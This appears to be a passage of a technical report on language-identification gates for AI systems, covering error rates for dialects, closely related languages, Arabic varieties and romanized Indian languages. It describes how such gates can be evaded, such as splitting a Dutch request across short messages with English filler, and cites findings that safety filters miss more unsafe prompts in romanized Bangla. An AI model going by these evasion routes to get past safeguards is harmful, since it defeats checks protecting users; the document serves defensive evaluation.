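Short messages cause more false rejections for some English speakers than for others. Researchers documented this in 2016 and 2017 with tweets in African American English, a dialect of American English with its own grammar and vocabulary. Its speakers can leave out "is", as in "he woke". Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, found that langid.py labelled 13.2 percent of tweets associated with African American neighbourhoods as non-English, against 7.6 percent of tweets associated with white neighbourhoods. They then checked 300 tweets that identifiers had labelled non-English and found only three that were clearly in another language.

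The two groups of tweets differed in length, which could have explained part of this gap. Blodgett and O'Connor therefore compared tweets of similar length in a larger study. They started with 59.2 million American tweets from 2013 and used a statistical model that linked words to the census demographics of the places where people tweeted. They then drew 2,500 tweets per group in each of four length ranges, choosing from those the model associated most strongly with African American or white neighbourhoods. The groups reflect the language of the tweets and where they came from, so the person who wrote a given tweet may be neither African American nor white.

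Nearly all 20,000 tweets were in English. If a gate admits only tweets that an identifier labels English, its false rejection rate is therefore the share that the identifier did not label English. The table gives this rate for the shortest and longest tweets.

| Identifier | Up to 5 words: African American | Up to 5 words: white | Over 15 words: African American | Over 15 words: white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
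| langid.py | 32.0% | 29.2% | 3.8% | 0.2% |
| IBM Watson | 37.2% | 22.1% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| Microsoft Azure | 12.4% | 5.8% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Twitter | 46.0% | 26.3% | 1.5% | 4.9% |

Twitter's identifier had the largest gap between the African American and white groups on short tweets, almost 20 percentage points. Microsoft's was the most accurate, but a gate using it would still have rejected short tweets in the African American group about twice as often as those in the white group. Short tweets matter because 41.7 percent of all tweets in the African American group had five words or fewer. On longer tweets the differences shrank to a few points, and Twitter's identifier made more mistakes on the white group.

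The problem extends beyond the United States. Blodgett, Wei and O'Connor (2017), in *A Dataset and Classifier for Recognizing Social Media English*, hand-labelled 10,502 tweets from around the world. They excluded automatically generated tweets and ambiguous ones, including some that contained only a name, such as "Vegas!". Among the remaining tweets, langid.py recognized 80.7 percent of English tweets with up to five words and 97.2 percent of those with 20 or more. It also mislabelled 10 percent of the shortest non-English tweets as English, compared with about 5 percent of longer ones. Both the false rejection rate and the leak rate were therefore higher for short messages.

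Training langid.py on tweets raised its recall for English from 88.6 to 94.0 percent, with almost no change in precision. Recall still varied widely between countries. The retrained program recognized 96.8 percent of English tweets from the United States but only 76.4 percent of the 161 from Indonesia.

Jurgens, Tsvetkov and Jurafsky (2017), in *Incorporating Dialectal Variability for Socially Equitable Language Identification*, studied 984,000 tweets containing health-related words from cities in 25 countries with English-speaking populations. In a sample of 1,000, 99.4 percent were in English. They estimated that langid.py and another common identifier, CLD2, recognized a smaller share of tweets as English in countries with lower scores on the Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, education and income. A new identifier, trained on more varied text, improved recall by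 23.9 percent for Nigeria and 17.4 percent for India.

These studies tested identifiers that are now at least nine years old, so their percentages cannot be used as error rates for a current gate. The closest to a recent re-test is *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025), which examined 16 filters for selecting the text that trains language models. Thirteen were more likely to remove web documents in African American English than documents in the English associated with white Americans. A fastText language filter was among those that gave the African American English documents lower scores. The paper compared normalized scores, which show the direction of the difference but not how many documents a gate would reject.

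Other evidence suggests that the problem is small for long texts. *Dolma* (2024), an open collection of training text, tested its fastText filter on a corpus of spoken and written English from nine countries. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter recognized every document as English. Those texts are typically about 2,000 words long, so the result may not hold for a five-word message. To find out, a developer would need to collect short messages from the assistant's users, including speakers of different dialects, and measure the false rejection rate for each group.

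### Judging a message or a conversation

A low error rate per message can still affect many conversations. If a gate wrongly rejects 1 percent of English messages and the errors are independent, about 18 percent of conversations with 20 English messages would contain at least one wrong rejection (1 − 0.99^20). At an error rate of 2 percent, about 33 percent would.

Errors are unlikely to be independent, because a person whose spelling or dialect causes one rejection will probably write the same way again. In an extreme case, a gate might wrongly reject 20 percent of the messages from one user in twenty and none from anyone else. The average is still 1 percent per message, but only about 5 percent of 20-message conversations contain a wrong rejection. The affected users lose an average of four messages out of 20, which makes the assistant almost unusable for them.

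One remedy is to judge a short message together with earlier ones. Zubiaga and colleagues suggest looking at a user's previous tweets when a tweet is very short, and Kim and colleagues recommend using user profiles or conversation history for inputs such as "ja". Jurgens and colleagues used this idea to build their training data. They treated all of a person's tweets as being in one language if the person had written at least 20 tweets and an identifier had assigned 95 percent of them to that language. They checked 500 tweets that the identifier had assigned to a language other than the person's usual one, and found that it was wrong on 98.6 percent of them.

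That figure comes from people who had no reason to deceive an identifier. A gate that followed the same rule would admit a Dutch request from anyone who had first written 19 messages in English. Pooling the whole conversation has a similar weakness. In the invented example with English and Dutch, if each Dutch word halves the odds in favour of English, those odds are still about a billion to one after 40 English words and a ten-word Dutch request. The user could write almost 40 words of Dutch before the odds became even.

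A shorter window reduces this problem. The gate could judge long messages on their own and add earlier text to a short message only until it has ten words. "Ok" after nine English words would pass easily. A four-word Dutch message after six English words would get an 80 percent probability of being English (odds of four to one). The gate would admit it at a threshold of 0.5 and leave it undecided at 0.9. Someone could therefore spread a Dutch request over several short messages, with English filler between them, and the assistant would read the parts together.

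A check for unexpected scripts could catch some short messages without using context. For example, a single Greek word would fail it. Kim and colleagues consider such a check more practical in some cases than identifying the language. It would not catch Dutch, which uses the same letters as English. To measure the leak rate of a gate that uses earlier messages, a developer has to test whole conversations in which the language changes at different points, because testing messages separately would miss the leaks that follow a change of language.

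## Czech and Slovak, Danish and Norwegian: telling closely related languages apart

Closely related languages can share whole sentences. "Je to obrovský problém" ("It is a huge problem") is correct in both Czech and Slovak, but an identifier that returns one label per text has to pick one. *CHALIS* (Tichý and Libovický, 2026) presents a benchmark built around this difficulty, covering four language pairs: Czech and Slovak, Danish and Norwegian, Spanish and Catalan, and Portuguese and Galician.

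A gate will probably often have to tell such languages apart. For example, a Czech company that has tested its assistant's safeguards only in Czech can put a Czech-only gate in front of the assistant. Slovaks will still write to the assistant, because most of them understand Czech.

### Finding sentences that fit two languages

Tichý and Libovický chose their sentences in four steps.

1. They listed the 10,000 most frequent words in each language, mostly from news text, and kept the words that appeared on both lists of a pair. Czech and Slovak had 2,339 words in common, and Danish and Norwegian had 4,266.
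2. They collected every sentence that consisted entirely of shared words.
3. They scored each sentence with two statistical models, one per language, that estimate how probable a sequence of words is. They combined the two scores to find the sentences most plausible in both languages.
4. They removed near-duplicates and sentences made up largely of names, then gave 1,200 sentences per pair to native speakers or advanced students, who marked each one as valid or invalid in their language.

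The resulting "joint" subset contains sentences valid in both languages of a pair, including 655 for Czech and Slovak and 1,143 for Portuguese and Galician. The "single" subset contains sentences valid in only one, including 491 in Czech and 361 in Danish. Most sentences are short, with averages of six to nine words. Because the procedure is designed to select hard cases, the results are not error rates for ordinary Czech or Danish.

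### Two correct answers and one label

Tichý and Libovický tested four identifiers: Meta's fastText model for 218 languages, OpenLID, GlotLID, and GCLD3, a small neural network designed for the Chrome browser. On the single subset, F1 scores ranged from 0.71 (GCLD3) to 0.95 (OpenLID and GlotLID) for Czech, and from 0.76 to 0.90 for Danish and Norwegian.

For sentences in the joint subset, either language in a pair is correct, so the benchmark records how often each identifier chose each language. The table gives these percentages. Where they add up to less than 100, the identifier gave the remaining sentences a label from outside the pair.

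| Identifier | Czech / Slovak | Spanish / Catalan | Portuguese / Galician | Norwegian / Danish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fastText | 38 / 62 | 76 / 15 | 85 / 15 | 56 / 43 |
| OpenLID | 91 / 9 | 72 / 1 | 68 / 31 | 67 / 29 |
| GlotLID | 83 / 17 | 81 / 12 | 97 / 2 | 57 / 43 |
| GCLD3 | 71 / 21 | 55 / 34 | 50 / 47 | 44 / 50 |

The identifiers mostly favour the language with more digital text, although fastText favours Slovak over Czech. The joint Czech-Slovak sentences are valid in both languages, so a gate that accepts only Czech or only Slovak should not reject any of them. A Czech-only gate would wrongly reject 62 percent of these sentences with fastText and 9 percent with OpenLID. A Slovak-only gate using OpenLID would wrongly reject 91 percent.

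OpenLID creates a further problem for a Spanish-only gate because it labeled 27 percent of the joint Spanish-Catalan sentences as a third language. A gate that admitted both Spanish and Catalan would still reject those sentences.

### A wrong label is not always a gap in the evidence

Tichý's *CHALIS* dataset lists "Neznamená to ale, že je to nemožné" ("But that doesn't mean it's impossible") as valid in both Czech and Slovak. Suppose a Slovak customer sends this sentence and the identifier labels it Czech. The label is wrong about the customer's language, but a content filter receives only the characters, which are the same whether a Czech or a Slovak typed them. The company's Czech tests apply to this sentence as much as to any other Czech sentence, so admitting it leaves no gap in the safety case.

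This affects how a developer should count leaks. Suppose Slovak customers send 1,000 messages, of which 100 are also valid Czech. The gate admits 90 of those 100 and 30 of the other 900. The leak rate is 12 percent (120 of 1,000) when counted by the writer's language, but 3.3 percent (30 of 900) when counted by the text. The safety case should use the second figure. The gate also wrongly rejects ten messages that are valid Czech.

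The most obvious limit of this argument is that the same words can mean different things in closely related languages. "Horká čokoláda" is hot chocolate in Czech but dark chocolate in Slovak. "Han er rar" means "He is nice" in Danish but "He is odd" in Norwegian. An insult filter that passes this sentence is right if the writer is Danish but may be wrong if the writer is Norwegian. Tests in Danish show how the filter treats these words, but not whether that treatment is correct when a Norwegian writes them.

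The assistant may also reply in a language outside the declared scope. If a Slovak customer's first message is valid in both Czech and Slovak and the next is plainly Slovak, the model may start answering in Slovak, and the output filter then has to check text in a language nobody tested it on.

Longer messages are also less likely to be valid in both languages. If one Slovak sentence in ten were also valid Czech, and sentences were independent, only one three-sentence message in a thousand would be valid Czech throughout. A long message from a Slovak customer is therefore very unlikely to be covered by the Czech tests, even if the identifier labels it Czech.

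"Ale nie je to tak" ("But it isn't so") is valid only in Slovak, because a Czech would write "není" instead of "nie je". If the gate admits this sentence as Czech, it has let in Slovak text. A Czech filter probably works better on Slovak than on Finnish, but the company would have to test it on Slovak sentences to be sure.

Burchell, Birch and colleagues (2023), in *An Open Dataset and Model for Language Identification*, found that the first version of OpenLID almost never recognized Yue Chinese (F1 0.006) and usually labelled it as Chinese in traditional characters. The test sentences were in formal Yue, and four native speakers could not confidently tell them from formal Chinese either. Most of these errors would therefore matter little to a gate that admits only Chinese. This may not apply to colloquial Yue, which made up much of OpenLID's Yue training text but little or none of the test.

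### How often Slovak passes for Czech

For a Czech-only gate, the most important figure is the share of Slovak-only sentences that an identifier labels as Czech, and CHALIS does not provide it. Of the 1,200 sentences for this pair, 655 were valid in both languages and 491 only in Czech, so at most 54 were valid only in Slovak. Tichý and Libovický did not report results for languages with so few sentences.

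In an older test on easier text, OpenLID rarely mistook Slovak for Czech. Burchell and colleagues tested it on 1,012 professionally translated sentences from web articles in each of 201 languages. They report a false positive rate of 0.0015 percent for Czech, which is three of the roughly 202,400 sentences in other languages. Even if all three were Slovak, they would make up only 0.3 percent of the Slovak sentences. The rate for short Slovak messages could be much higher.

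The same calculation shows how a low false positive rate pooled over many languages can hide a high error rate for one of them. For Bosnian, the false positive rate was 0.094 percent, or 190 sentences. If all of them were Croatian, a Bosnian-only gate would have admitted 19 percent of the Croatian sentences.

Broad benchmarks can understate how often closely related languages are confused. In their paper on OpenLID-v3, Fedorova and colleagues report a false positive rate for Danish of 0.003 percent on a benchmark of more than 200 language varieties, but 2 percent on SLIDE, a collection of mostly Scandinavian sentences. SLIDE allows a sentence to have several correct labels, so labeling a Norwegian sentence as Danish is not an error if the sentence is also valid Danish. The 2 percent figure is therefore more useful for a Danish-only gate, although SLIDE's sentences are cleaner than most chat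 messages.

Some benchmarks still give one label to sentences for which two would be correct. A native Norwegian speaker rechecked a test set in Nynorsk, one of the two written standards of Norwegian, and found that 40 percent of the samples were also valid in the other standard, Bokmål. An identifier that answered "Bokmål" for those samples would have lost points for a correct answer. Fedorova and colleagues therefore also use a "loose" score, which accepts any valid label.

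Most confusion between related languages can't be excused in this way. Fedorova and colleagues examined mislabelled sentences from parliamentary debates in Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian, taking a separate sample for each kind of mix-up. Only about a fifth had no clear sign of which language they were in. Others contained signs that a human reader would use, such as the Serbian spelling "videti" ("to see") where Bosnian and Croatian have "vidjeti". The identifiers seemed to give more weight to the many words the languages share than to these small but reliable differences.

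### Changed scripts and disguised spelling

CHALIS also tests the same languages written differently. Removing the accents from Czech, Slovak and Vietnamese text, as people often do when they type quickly, lowered F1 scores moderately, but most stayed above 0.80.

Changing the script lowered scores far more. Tichý and Libovický converted Russian, Bulgarian, Macedonian and Serbian from Cyrillic to Latin letters. The fastText model, OpenLID and GlotLID scored zero on all four languages. GCLD3 reached 0.76 on Russian and 0.68 on Bulgarian but failed on Macedonian and Serbian. All four identifiers scored zero on Kazakh in Arabic script.

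GCLD3's label set explains much of this pattern. The documentation for *CLD3*, by Salcianu, Golding and colleagues, lists separate labels for Russian and Bulgarian in Latin letters, but only Cyrillic labels for Macedonian, Serbian and Kazakh, so the program could not have correctly identified Latin-letter text in those three languages. Hindi also has a Latin-letter label, but informal typing in Indian languages is less regular than the CHALIS texts, which were produced by conversion software.

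A score of zero means the identifier never returned the correct label, but it does not show which label the text received instead. An English-only gate lets romanized Russian through only if the identifier labels it as English, so a developer would have to count those errors separately.

The English tests are easier to interpret because the correct label is also the one the gate admits. When the researchers put spaces between all the letters, three identifiers scored zero and fastText scored 0.12, so a gate that admits only text labelled English would reject nearly all of it. When they replaced letters with digits, as in "n00b", every identifier scored above 0.70. The identifiers did well on this test, but a gate whose declared scope covers only standard spelling would wrongly admit much of this text.

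A third way to disguise text is to replace some letters with identical-looking Cyrillic or Greek ones. OpenLID's F1 score on English fell to 0.54 on such text, so it still accepted much of the altered text. A separate check for mixed scripts would catch these letters without identifying the language.

### Merged labels and second opinions

When an identifier keeps confusing two languages, its developers can merge the two labels. OpenLID-v3 has one label for Bambara and Dyula, two mutually intelligible West African languages, and another for two varieties of Persian. The first version of OpenLID had an F1 score of only 0.04 for Dyula, so the developers lost little by merging it with Bambara.

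Merging two languages under one label raises the benchmark score without making the program better at telling them apart. Merging helps a company that has tested its safeguards in both Bambara and Dyula, because confusion between the two no longer causes false rejections. If the company has tested its safeguards only in Bambara, the gate will admit every Dyula message that receives the shared label. A test that uses the merged label will count these messages as correctly identified, so its results won't show that the gate is admitting messages in an untested language.

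Fedorova and colleagues found that OpenLID-v3 also applied its "not a language" label, meant for code and garbled characters, to colloquial sentences from the parliamentary debates, especially run-on sentences with little punctuation and many interjections. Many chat messages are written this way, so a Croatian-only gate using this identifier could reject informal but understandable Croatian.

Another option is to run two identifiers and accept a label only if both return it. Fedorova and colleagues did this with OpenLID-v3 and GlotLID. On SLIDE, the false positive rate for Danish fell from about 2 percent for either program alone to 1 percent for the pair. Recall also fell, from 84 percent for OpenLID-v3 and 86 percent for GlotLID to 81 percent. This trade-off might suit a Danish-only gate, since it would let through about half as many non-Danish sentences and reject only a few more Danish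 ones.

Requiring the two programs to agree removed a much larger share of the samples in some other languages, including 45 percent of those in Venetian, a regional language of north-eastern Italy. On a set of Twitter users writing in Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian, the programs never agreed on a correct label. A Croatian-only gate with this rule would have rejected every user in the set, including all 22 Croatian users.

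For the two Norwegian standards, Fedorova and colleagues recommend a model trained specifically to separate them. Results for Romansh, a group of closely related varieties with about 40,000 speakers in Switzerland, suggest that such models can work well. *Robust Language Identification for Romansh Varieties* (Model, Ahmadi and Vamvas, 2026) trained a simple classifier on words and character n-grams to distinguish six varieties. The classifier was 98.1 percent accurate on broadcast transcripts similar to some of its training data. On journalists' informal notes, accuracy fell to 90.7 percent, and the classifier recognized only 63.2 percent of the notes in the Puter variety.

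### Arabic: many varieties, one name

Cleaner data and two-stage models did not solve the larger problem of telling Arabic varieties apart. Arabic speakers use Modern Standard Arabic for formal purposes and regional dialects in everyday speech and informal writing. The dialects have no sharp boundaries between them and no standard spelling. OpenLID's average F1 score across all its languages was 0.93, but Burchell reports only 0.23 for Arabic varieties. The best result for any dialect was 0.49, for Moroccan Arabic.

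Requiring a single answer is part of the problem, because even moderately long sentences can be acceptable in several dialects, according to *Curriculum Learning and Pseudo-Labeling Improve the Generalization of Multi-Label Arabic Dialect Identification* (2026). *Arabic Dialect Identification under Scrutiny* (2023) recommends asking speakers whether a sentence is valid in their own dialect, then training a separate yes-or-no classifier for each dialect. People can usually judge this for their own dialect but find it hard to predict in which other countries speakers would accept the sentence.

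A yes-or-no classifier also suits a gate. If an assistant has been tested only in Egyptian Arabic, the gate must check whether a message is valid Egyptian Arabic, regardless of how many other dialects it also fits. Reliable counterexamples for training are hard to find because existing datasets usually label each sentence with only one dialect, and a sentence labelled Sudanese may be equally valid Egyptian. A classifier trained to treat that sentence as "not Egyptian" learns to reject text it should admit.

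OpenLID-v3 avoids having to tell eight Arabic dialects apart by merging them into one label. An Arabic-only gate can use that label, but the safety case then depends on which kinds of Arabic the company tested its safeguards on. If it tested only Modern Standard Arabic, the gate can correctly identify a message in Palestinian Arabic as Arabic and pass it to safeguards that nobody has tested on that dialect.

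Meta may have had a similar problem with Arabic dialects. In *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta's Impacts in Israel and Palestine in May 2021*, the consultancy BSR (2022) found that Meta had wrongly removed Arabic posts and penalized accounts during that month's violence. BSR named two possible causes for Meta to investigate. Posts may not have reached reviewers who understood their dialect, and the automatic classifiers may have made more errors on Palestinian Arabic.

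BSR thought the two causes were probably linked. The classifiers were trained on human reviewers' decisions, so a reviewer who misunderstood a Palestinian post could lead a classifier to make the same mistake. BSR recommended sending Arabic posts that might break the rules to reviewers by dialect or region, and assessing whether a classifier for specific dialects was feasible.

Meta (2025) reports launching such a routing system in November 2024. The system detects the dialect of Arabic content and gives priority to moderators most likely to understand it. Meta expects this to reduce moderation errors, but its update includes no figures on how often the system identifies the right dialect.

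## Hindi and other Indian languages typed in Latin letters

Many Indians type their own languages in Latin letters. The Hindi for "How are you?" is आप कैसे हैं in its usual script, Devanagari, but in a chat it is often "aap kaise hain". *The Invisible Gap* (Sharma, Meesala and colleagues, 2026) cites a collection of patients' WhatsApp messages in which 83 percent of the Hindi messages and 73 percent of the Telugu messages were romanized this way. One reason, according to *Modeling Romanized Hindi and Bengali* (Gharami, Muhtaseem and colleagues, 2025), is that Devanagari is slow to type on a 26-letter keyboard, since it has 47 basic letters plus vowel signs and joined forms.

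*Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai and colleagues, 2025) studied WhatsApp messages from pregnant women, mothers and caregivers to a non-profit health organization in India. In its test sample of 3,153 messages, 702 of 860 Hindi messages (82 percent) were romanized, compared with 165 of 418 Marathi messages (39 percent). How often people romanize therefore varies a lot between languages, and it may also vary between services.

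Khullar and colleagues asked eight language models to sort messages in native scripts and in Latin letters into three groups: emergency, non-emergency, or too little information to tell. The four best models correctly sorted an average of 83.4 percent of the non-emergency messages in native scripts, but only 67.4 percent of those in Latin letters. In most of the additional errors, the models answered "too little information". For emergencies the difference was small, with 66.8 percent correct in native scripts and 65.4 percent in Latin letters.

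People who type in Latin letters might also ask different questions, so the researchers ran two checks. First, they had GPT-4o translate 453 health prompts into both scripts. The models' F1 scores averaged 5.4 points lower on the romanized versions, even though the content was the same. Second, they had GPT-4o convert the real romanized messages back into native scripts. GPT-4o's F1 score on these messages rose from 75.9 to 80.1, slightly above its score on messages originally written in native scripts. The script itself seems to cause most of the gap. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may have a smaller gap.

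### Why identifiers struggle with romanized text

Devanagari script alone narrows the choice to Hindi, Marathi, Nepali and a few other languages. Latin letters leave far more candidates. In the collection that Meister and colleagues used to test identifiers, 1,700 of the 1,940 labels are for text in Latin script. Russian typed in Latin letters has the same problem, and three of the four identifiers in the CHALIS tests never recognized it.

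Spelling is the next problem, because most Indian languages have no standard spelling in Latin letters. Benton and colleagues list four spellings that people have used for one word meaning "complete":

- sampoorn
- samporan
- sampuran
- sumpoorn

A reader can easily tell that "sumpoorn" and "sampuran" are the same word, but an identifier that counts character n-grams has much less evidence of this, because the two spellings share no 3-grams. If it has learned only one of them, the other gives it no direct evidence of the language.

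The word lists that Benton and colleagues used for 11 South Asian languages average 2.8 Latin spellings per word. If every word had that many spellings, a ten-word sentence could be written in about 30,000 ways.

Romanization also removes the most visible difference between Hindi and Urdu, which is their scripts. Speakers of the two languages can largely understand each other, and in Latin letters the text can be almost identical. People have used all four spellings of "complete" in both languages. A short romanized sentence may therefore be valid in both, like the shared Czech and Slovak sentences in CHALIS.

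### Machine-made and human-written test text

*Bhasha-Abhijnaanam* (Madhani, Khapra and Kunchukuttan, 2023) measured how much harder romanized text is to identify. Its benchmark covers the 22 languages listed in India's constitution, with test sentences in native scripts for all of them and romanized sentences for 21. For 10 of those 21, annotators rewrote sentences in Latin letters in whatever way felt natural. The romanized sentences for the other 11 came from Dakshina, an older collection in which people had done the same with Wikipedia sentences.

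The language identifier IndicLID was nearly 99 percent accurate on native scripts and 80.4 percent accurate on romanized text in 20 languages. It recognized 97 percent of romanized Kannada sentences, but only 53 percent of Hindi and 46 percent of Urdu. Most mistakes were between similar languages, and accuracy was lowest for sentences of fewer than ten words.

The romanized text used to train IndicLID was almost entirely machine-generated. Madhani and colleagues found hardly any public collections of romanized Indian text, so they used a program called IndicXlit to convert native-script sentences into Latin letters. To see how much this mattered, they converted the test sentences with the same program, and IndicLID's accuracy on that version of the test was 96.0 percent.

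The 96.0 percent figure would mislead someone reviewing a safety case. It implies about 40 mistakes per 1,000 romanized messages, but the identifier made 196 per 1,000 on text with human spelling. IndicXlit spells a word the same way every time, so the machine-made test mainly measures whether the identifier can recognize IndicXlit's spelling, which users of an assistant do not follow.

Machine-generated test text can also make the differences between identifiers look smaller. Benton and colleagues compared fastText identifiers trained on different data. Accuracy ranged from 82.2 to 90.5 percent on human spelling, but only from 87.2 to 93.1 percent on spelling generated by IndicXlit. A developer choosing an identifier by the second test would see less benefit in a better one.

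Even the human-written sentences are easier to identify than chat messages. Their writers copied existing sentences, many from an encyclopedia, and Madhani and colleagues acknowledge that real text may be ungrammatical or mix scripts. A developer is therefore likely to see more errors on messages from users.

### Training on varied spelling

Benton and colleagues improved the results by making the machine's spelling less consistent. Their method has four steps.

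1. They train a conversion program on word lists that give several Latin spellings for many words.
2. For each word in a native-script sentence, the program finds the eight most likely spellings and scores them.
3. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities.
4. The program picks one spelling at random according to those probabilities, and picks again the next time the word appears.

Suppose the program gives "sampoorn" a probability of 0.5, "sampuran" 0.3 and "sumpoorn" 0.2. If it always chose the most likely spelling, 1,000 occurrences of the word would all become "sampoorn". If it chooses at random according to these probabilities, the identifier learns from about 500, 300 and 200 examples of the three spellings and can link the n-grams in all of them to Hindi.

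Benton and colleagues tested the effect of this variation by training fastText identifiers on the same sentences, converted by the same program, and changing only how the program chose its spellings. Accuracy on human-written text in 11 languages was 81.3 percent when the program always chose the most likely spelling and 88.2 percent when it chose randomly. Training on IndicXlit's conversions gave 82.2 percent, slightly better than the first result, so the improvement came from the varied spellings and not from a more accurate conversion program.

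The table gives results on the full romanized benchmark. The sampled training text is ten differently spelled copies of the sentences, added to the original IndicXlit version.

| Identifier and training text | Accuracy | Macro-averaged F1 |
|---|---|---|
| IndicLID, IndicXlit spelling | 80.4% | 74.7% |
| fastText, IndicXlit spelling | 80.7% | 71.6% |
| fastText, sampled spelling added | 90.5% | 85.4% |
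| fastText, sampled spelling and web text added | 92.2% | 88.2% |

The best identifier made about 60 percent fewer errors than IndicLID and is a much simpler program. IndicLID passes difficult romanized sentences to a large neural network, which limits it to about ten sentences per second, while its fastText component alone can process about 37,000. A gate that checks every message can use the simpler design without losing accuracy.

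Hindi and Urdu remained difficult to identify. Sampled spelling raised recall on the 11-language development set from 59.9 to 85.7 percent for Hindi and from 42.8 to 64.6 percent for Urdu, so more than a third of romanized Urdu sentences still received another label.

### A test without English

None of these results gives the leak rate of an English-only gate. Benton and colleagues made their identifiers choose among 20 Indian languages, so English was not a possible answer. Adding a label for English could leave the results almost unchanged or turn many correct answers into leaks.

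IndicLID has a label for English, but the benchmark has no English sentences. IndicLID recognized 53.3 percent of the romanized Hindi sentences, so it can have labelled at most 46.7 percent of them as English. The true share is probably far lower, since Madhani and colleagues found that it mainly confused Hindi with Maithili, Urdu and Punjabi. An English-only gate would still correctly reject Hindi sentences given those labels.

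A high score for Hindi does not guarantee a low leak rate either. The table shows two invented identifiers, each tested on 1,000 romanized Hindi messages.

| Identifier | Labelled Hindi | Labelled another Indian language | Labelled English | Recall for Hindi | Leak rate at an English-only gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 530 | 460 | 10 | 53% | 1% |
| B | 850 | 50 | 100 | 85% | 10% |

Identifier B is much better at recognizing Hindi, but it lets through ten times as many Hindi messages.

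The benchmark also leaves out some of the sentences most likely to pass as English. Madhani and colleagues removed about 7 percent of the romanized Dakshina sentences, including 385 of 5,001 in Hindi, because they contained only names or English loanwords or because annotators could not determine the language. Removing them was sensible for comparing Indian languages, but they are among the most important sentences to test for an English-only gate.

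Ordinary Hindi words can look like English too. *KiranaBench* (2026), which tests whether language models can run a neighbourhood shop, uses a list of romanized Hindi words to decide the language of an e-mail. The list leaves out eight words that its designers also considered ordinary English: "do", "main", "lo", "de", "hum", "hun", "se" and "hi". In "do kilo de do" ("give me two kilos"), three of the four words are among the omitted words, and the fourth, "kilo", is the same in English. *KiranaBench* also counted order forms in mixed Hindi and English as English until its designers excluded product codes and quantities.

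Identifiers can also mistake English for an Indian language. The web text that gave Benton and colleagues their best result contains English labelled as Indian languages, such as "Happy Holi quotes and status", which is labelled Gujarati. This does little harm in a test without English, but in an English-only gate, an identifier trained on such examples might reject English messages, especially those about Indian subjects.

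To measure the leak rate, a developer would have to add an English label and test the identifier on romanized messages typed by real users, including short ones and ones full of loanwords. To measure false rejections, the developer would also need English messages from Indian users.

### The right language in an untested script

As with the Arabic dialects, an identifier can label the language correctly and still cause a leak. Suppose a company has tested its safeguards in Hindi, but only in Devanagari, and puts a Hindi-only gate in front of its assistant. A customer writes "aap kaise hain", the identifier correctly labels it Hindi, and the gate admits Hindi in Latin letters, which the company never tested.

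*BanglaShield* (Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues, 2026) romanized 1,351 unsafe prompts written in Bangla (Bengali) and tested three existing safety filters on both versions. The table shows the share of unsafe prompts that each filter classified as safe.

| Filter | Bangla script | Latin letters |
|---|---|---|
| IndicGuard | 30.3% | 62.9% |
| PolyGuard | 32.7% | 60.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.3% | 51.8% |

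IndicGuard and PolyGuard missed about twice as many unsafe prompts in Latin letters as in native script. Llama Guard 3 did slightly better on the romanized prompts but still missed more than half of them. A developer therefore cannot assume that results in one script will hold in another, or predict which script will be worse.

The published scores for IndicGuard would not have revealed the problem, because the Bengali score does not cover Bengali in Latin letters. In *IndicGuard*, Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) trained the filter on text in ten Indian languages, most of it machine-translated. They report an F1 score of 0.878 for Bengali prompts, close to the 0.891 for English. A company could reasonably conclude from these scores that the filter works in Bengali.

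A missed prompt does not always lead to a harmful answer. Kabir and colleagues also tested six language models on the more serious requests. With IndicGuard in front of them, the models complied with an average of 16.5 percent of requests in Bangla script and 22.6 percent of those in Latin letters. The share of prompts the filter missed rose much more. Two of the models complied less often with romanized requests, apparently because they did not understand them. A company cannot rely on this protection, since a newer model may understand romanized Bangla better.

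Kabir and colleagues trained their own filter on both Bangla and Latin script, and it missed only 0.4 percent of the unsafe romanized prompts. Its F1 score on romanized text was 84.4 percent, compared with 39.4 percent for a version trained only on Bangla script. But the same translation model had romanized both the training and the test prompts, and nobody checked its output by hand. The filter might do worse on prompts that people have typed, since IndicLID's accuracy fell from 96.0 percent on machine-romanized text to 80.4 percent on text romanized by people.

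### Labels for a language and its script

Some identifiers use labels that combine a standard language code with a standard script code. For example, hin_Deva means Hindi in Devanagari, and hin_Latn means Hindi in Latin letters. With these labels, the company can describe its declared scope precisely and admit only hin_Deva.

| Message | Language label | Gate that admits "Hindi" | Language-and-script label | Gate that admits hin_Deva |
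|---|---|---|---|---|
| आप कैसे हैं | Hindi | correct admission | hin_Deva | correct admission |
| aap kaise hain | Hindi | leak | hin_Latn | correct rejection |
| How are you? | English | correct rejection | eng_Latn | correct rejection |

For this gate, a script check could do most of what a language identifier does. Devanagari and Latin letters have separate character codes, so a program can count them without any training. Setting a limit on Latin letters is harder. *KiranaBench* treats an e-mail as Hindi if it has at least half as many Devanagari characters as Latin letters, so a message that is two-thirds Latin letters could still pass. A gate that allowed no Latin letters would reject Hindi messages containing a brand name or a web address.

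A script check does not help an English-only gate catch romanized Hindi, because it uses the same letters as English. The hin_Latn label helps here in a different way, by giving romanized Hindi a correct label other than English. The identifiers in *ILID* (Ingle and Mishra, 2025) lack such a label. Their 25 labels distinguish Sindhi in Devanagari (snd_Deva) from Sindhi in Perso-Arabic letters (snd_Arab), but English is the only label for text in Latin letters. They are meant for native scripts, on which they reach F1 scores of 0.96 or higher. If a developer used one in an English-only gate, "aap kaise hain" would have no correct label, and its letters would point towards English. Ingle and Mishra did not test this case, so the leak rate is unknown, but it could be very high.

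GCLD3 has a label for romanized Hindi, but a developer would still have to test how well GCLD3 recognizes the language as people actually spell it. That label would not cover romanized Telugu or Bengali, so an English-only gate needs a separate label and a separately measured leak rate for each language its users are likely to type.

Even if a gate checks the script of the input, the model may reply in a different script, which an output filter then has to handle. When Sharma and colleagues asked four models for romanized answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash used native script in 24 of 142 Telugu answers, and Qwen3.5-35B answered in English in 16 percent of the Kannada cases.

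A gate that admits only hin_Deva would also turn away about 82 percent of Hindi messages if the assistant's users wrote like those of the health organization. These would count as correct rejections, because romanized Hindi is outside the declared scope. The false rejection rate could therefore be close to zero even though most Hindi speakers were unable to use the assistant. To admit these messages, the company would have to test its safeguards on Hindi as people type it in Latin letters, with all its different spellings.

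## Sentences that mix two languages

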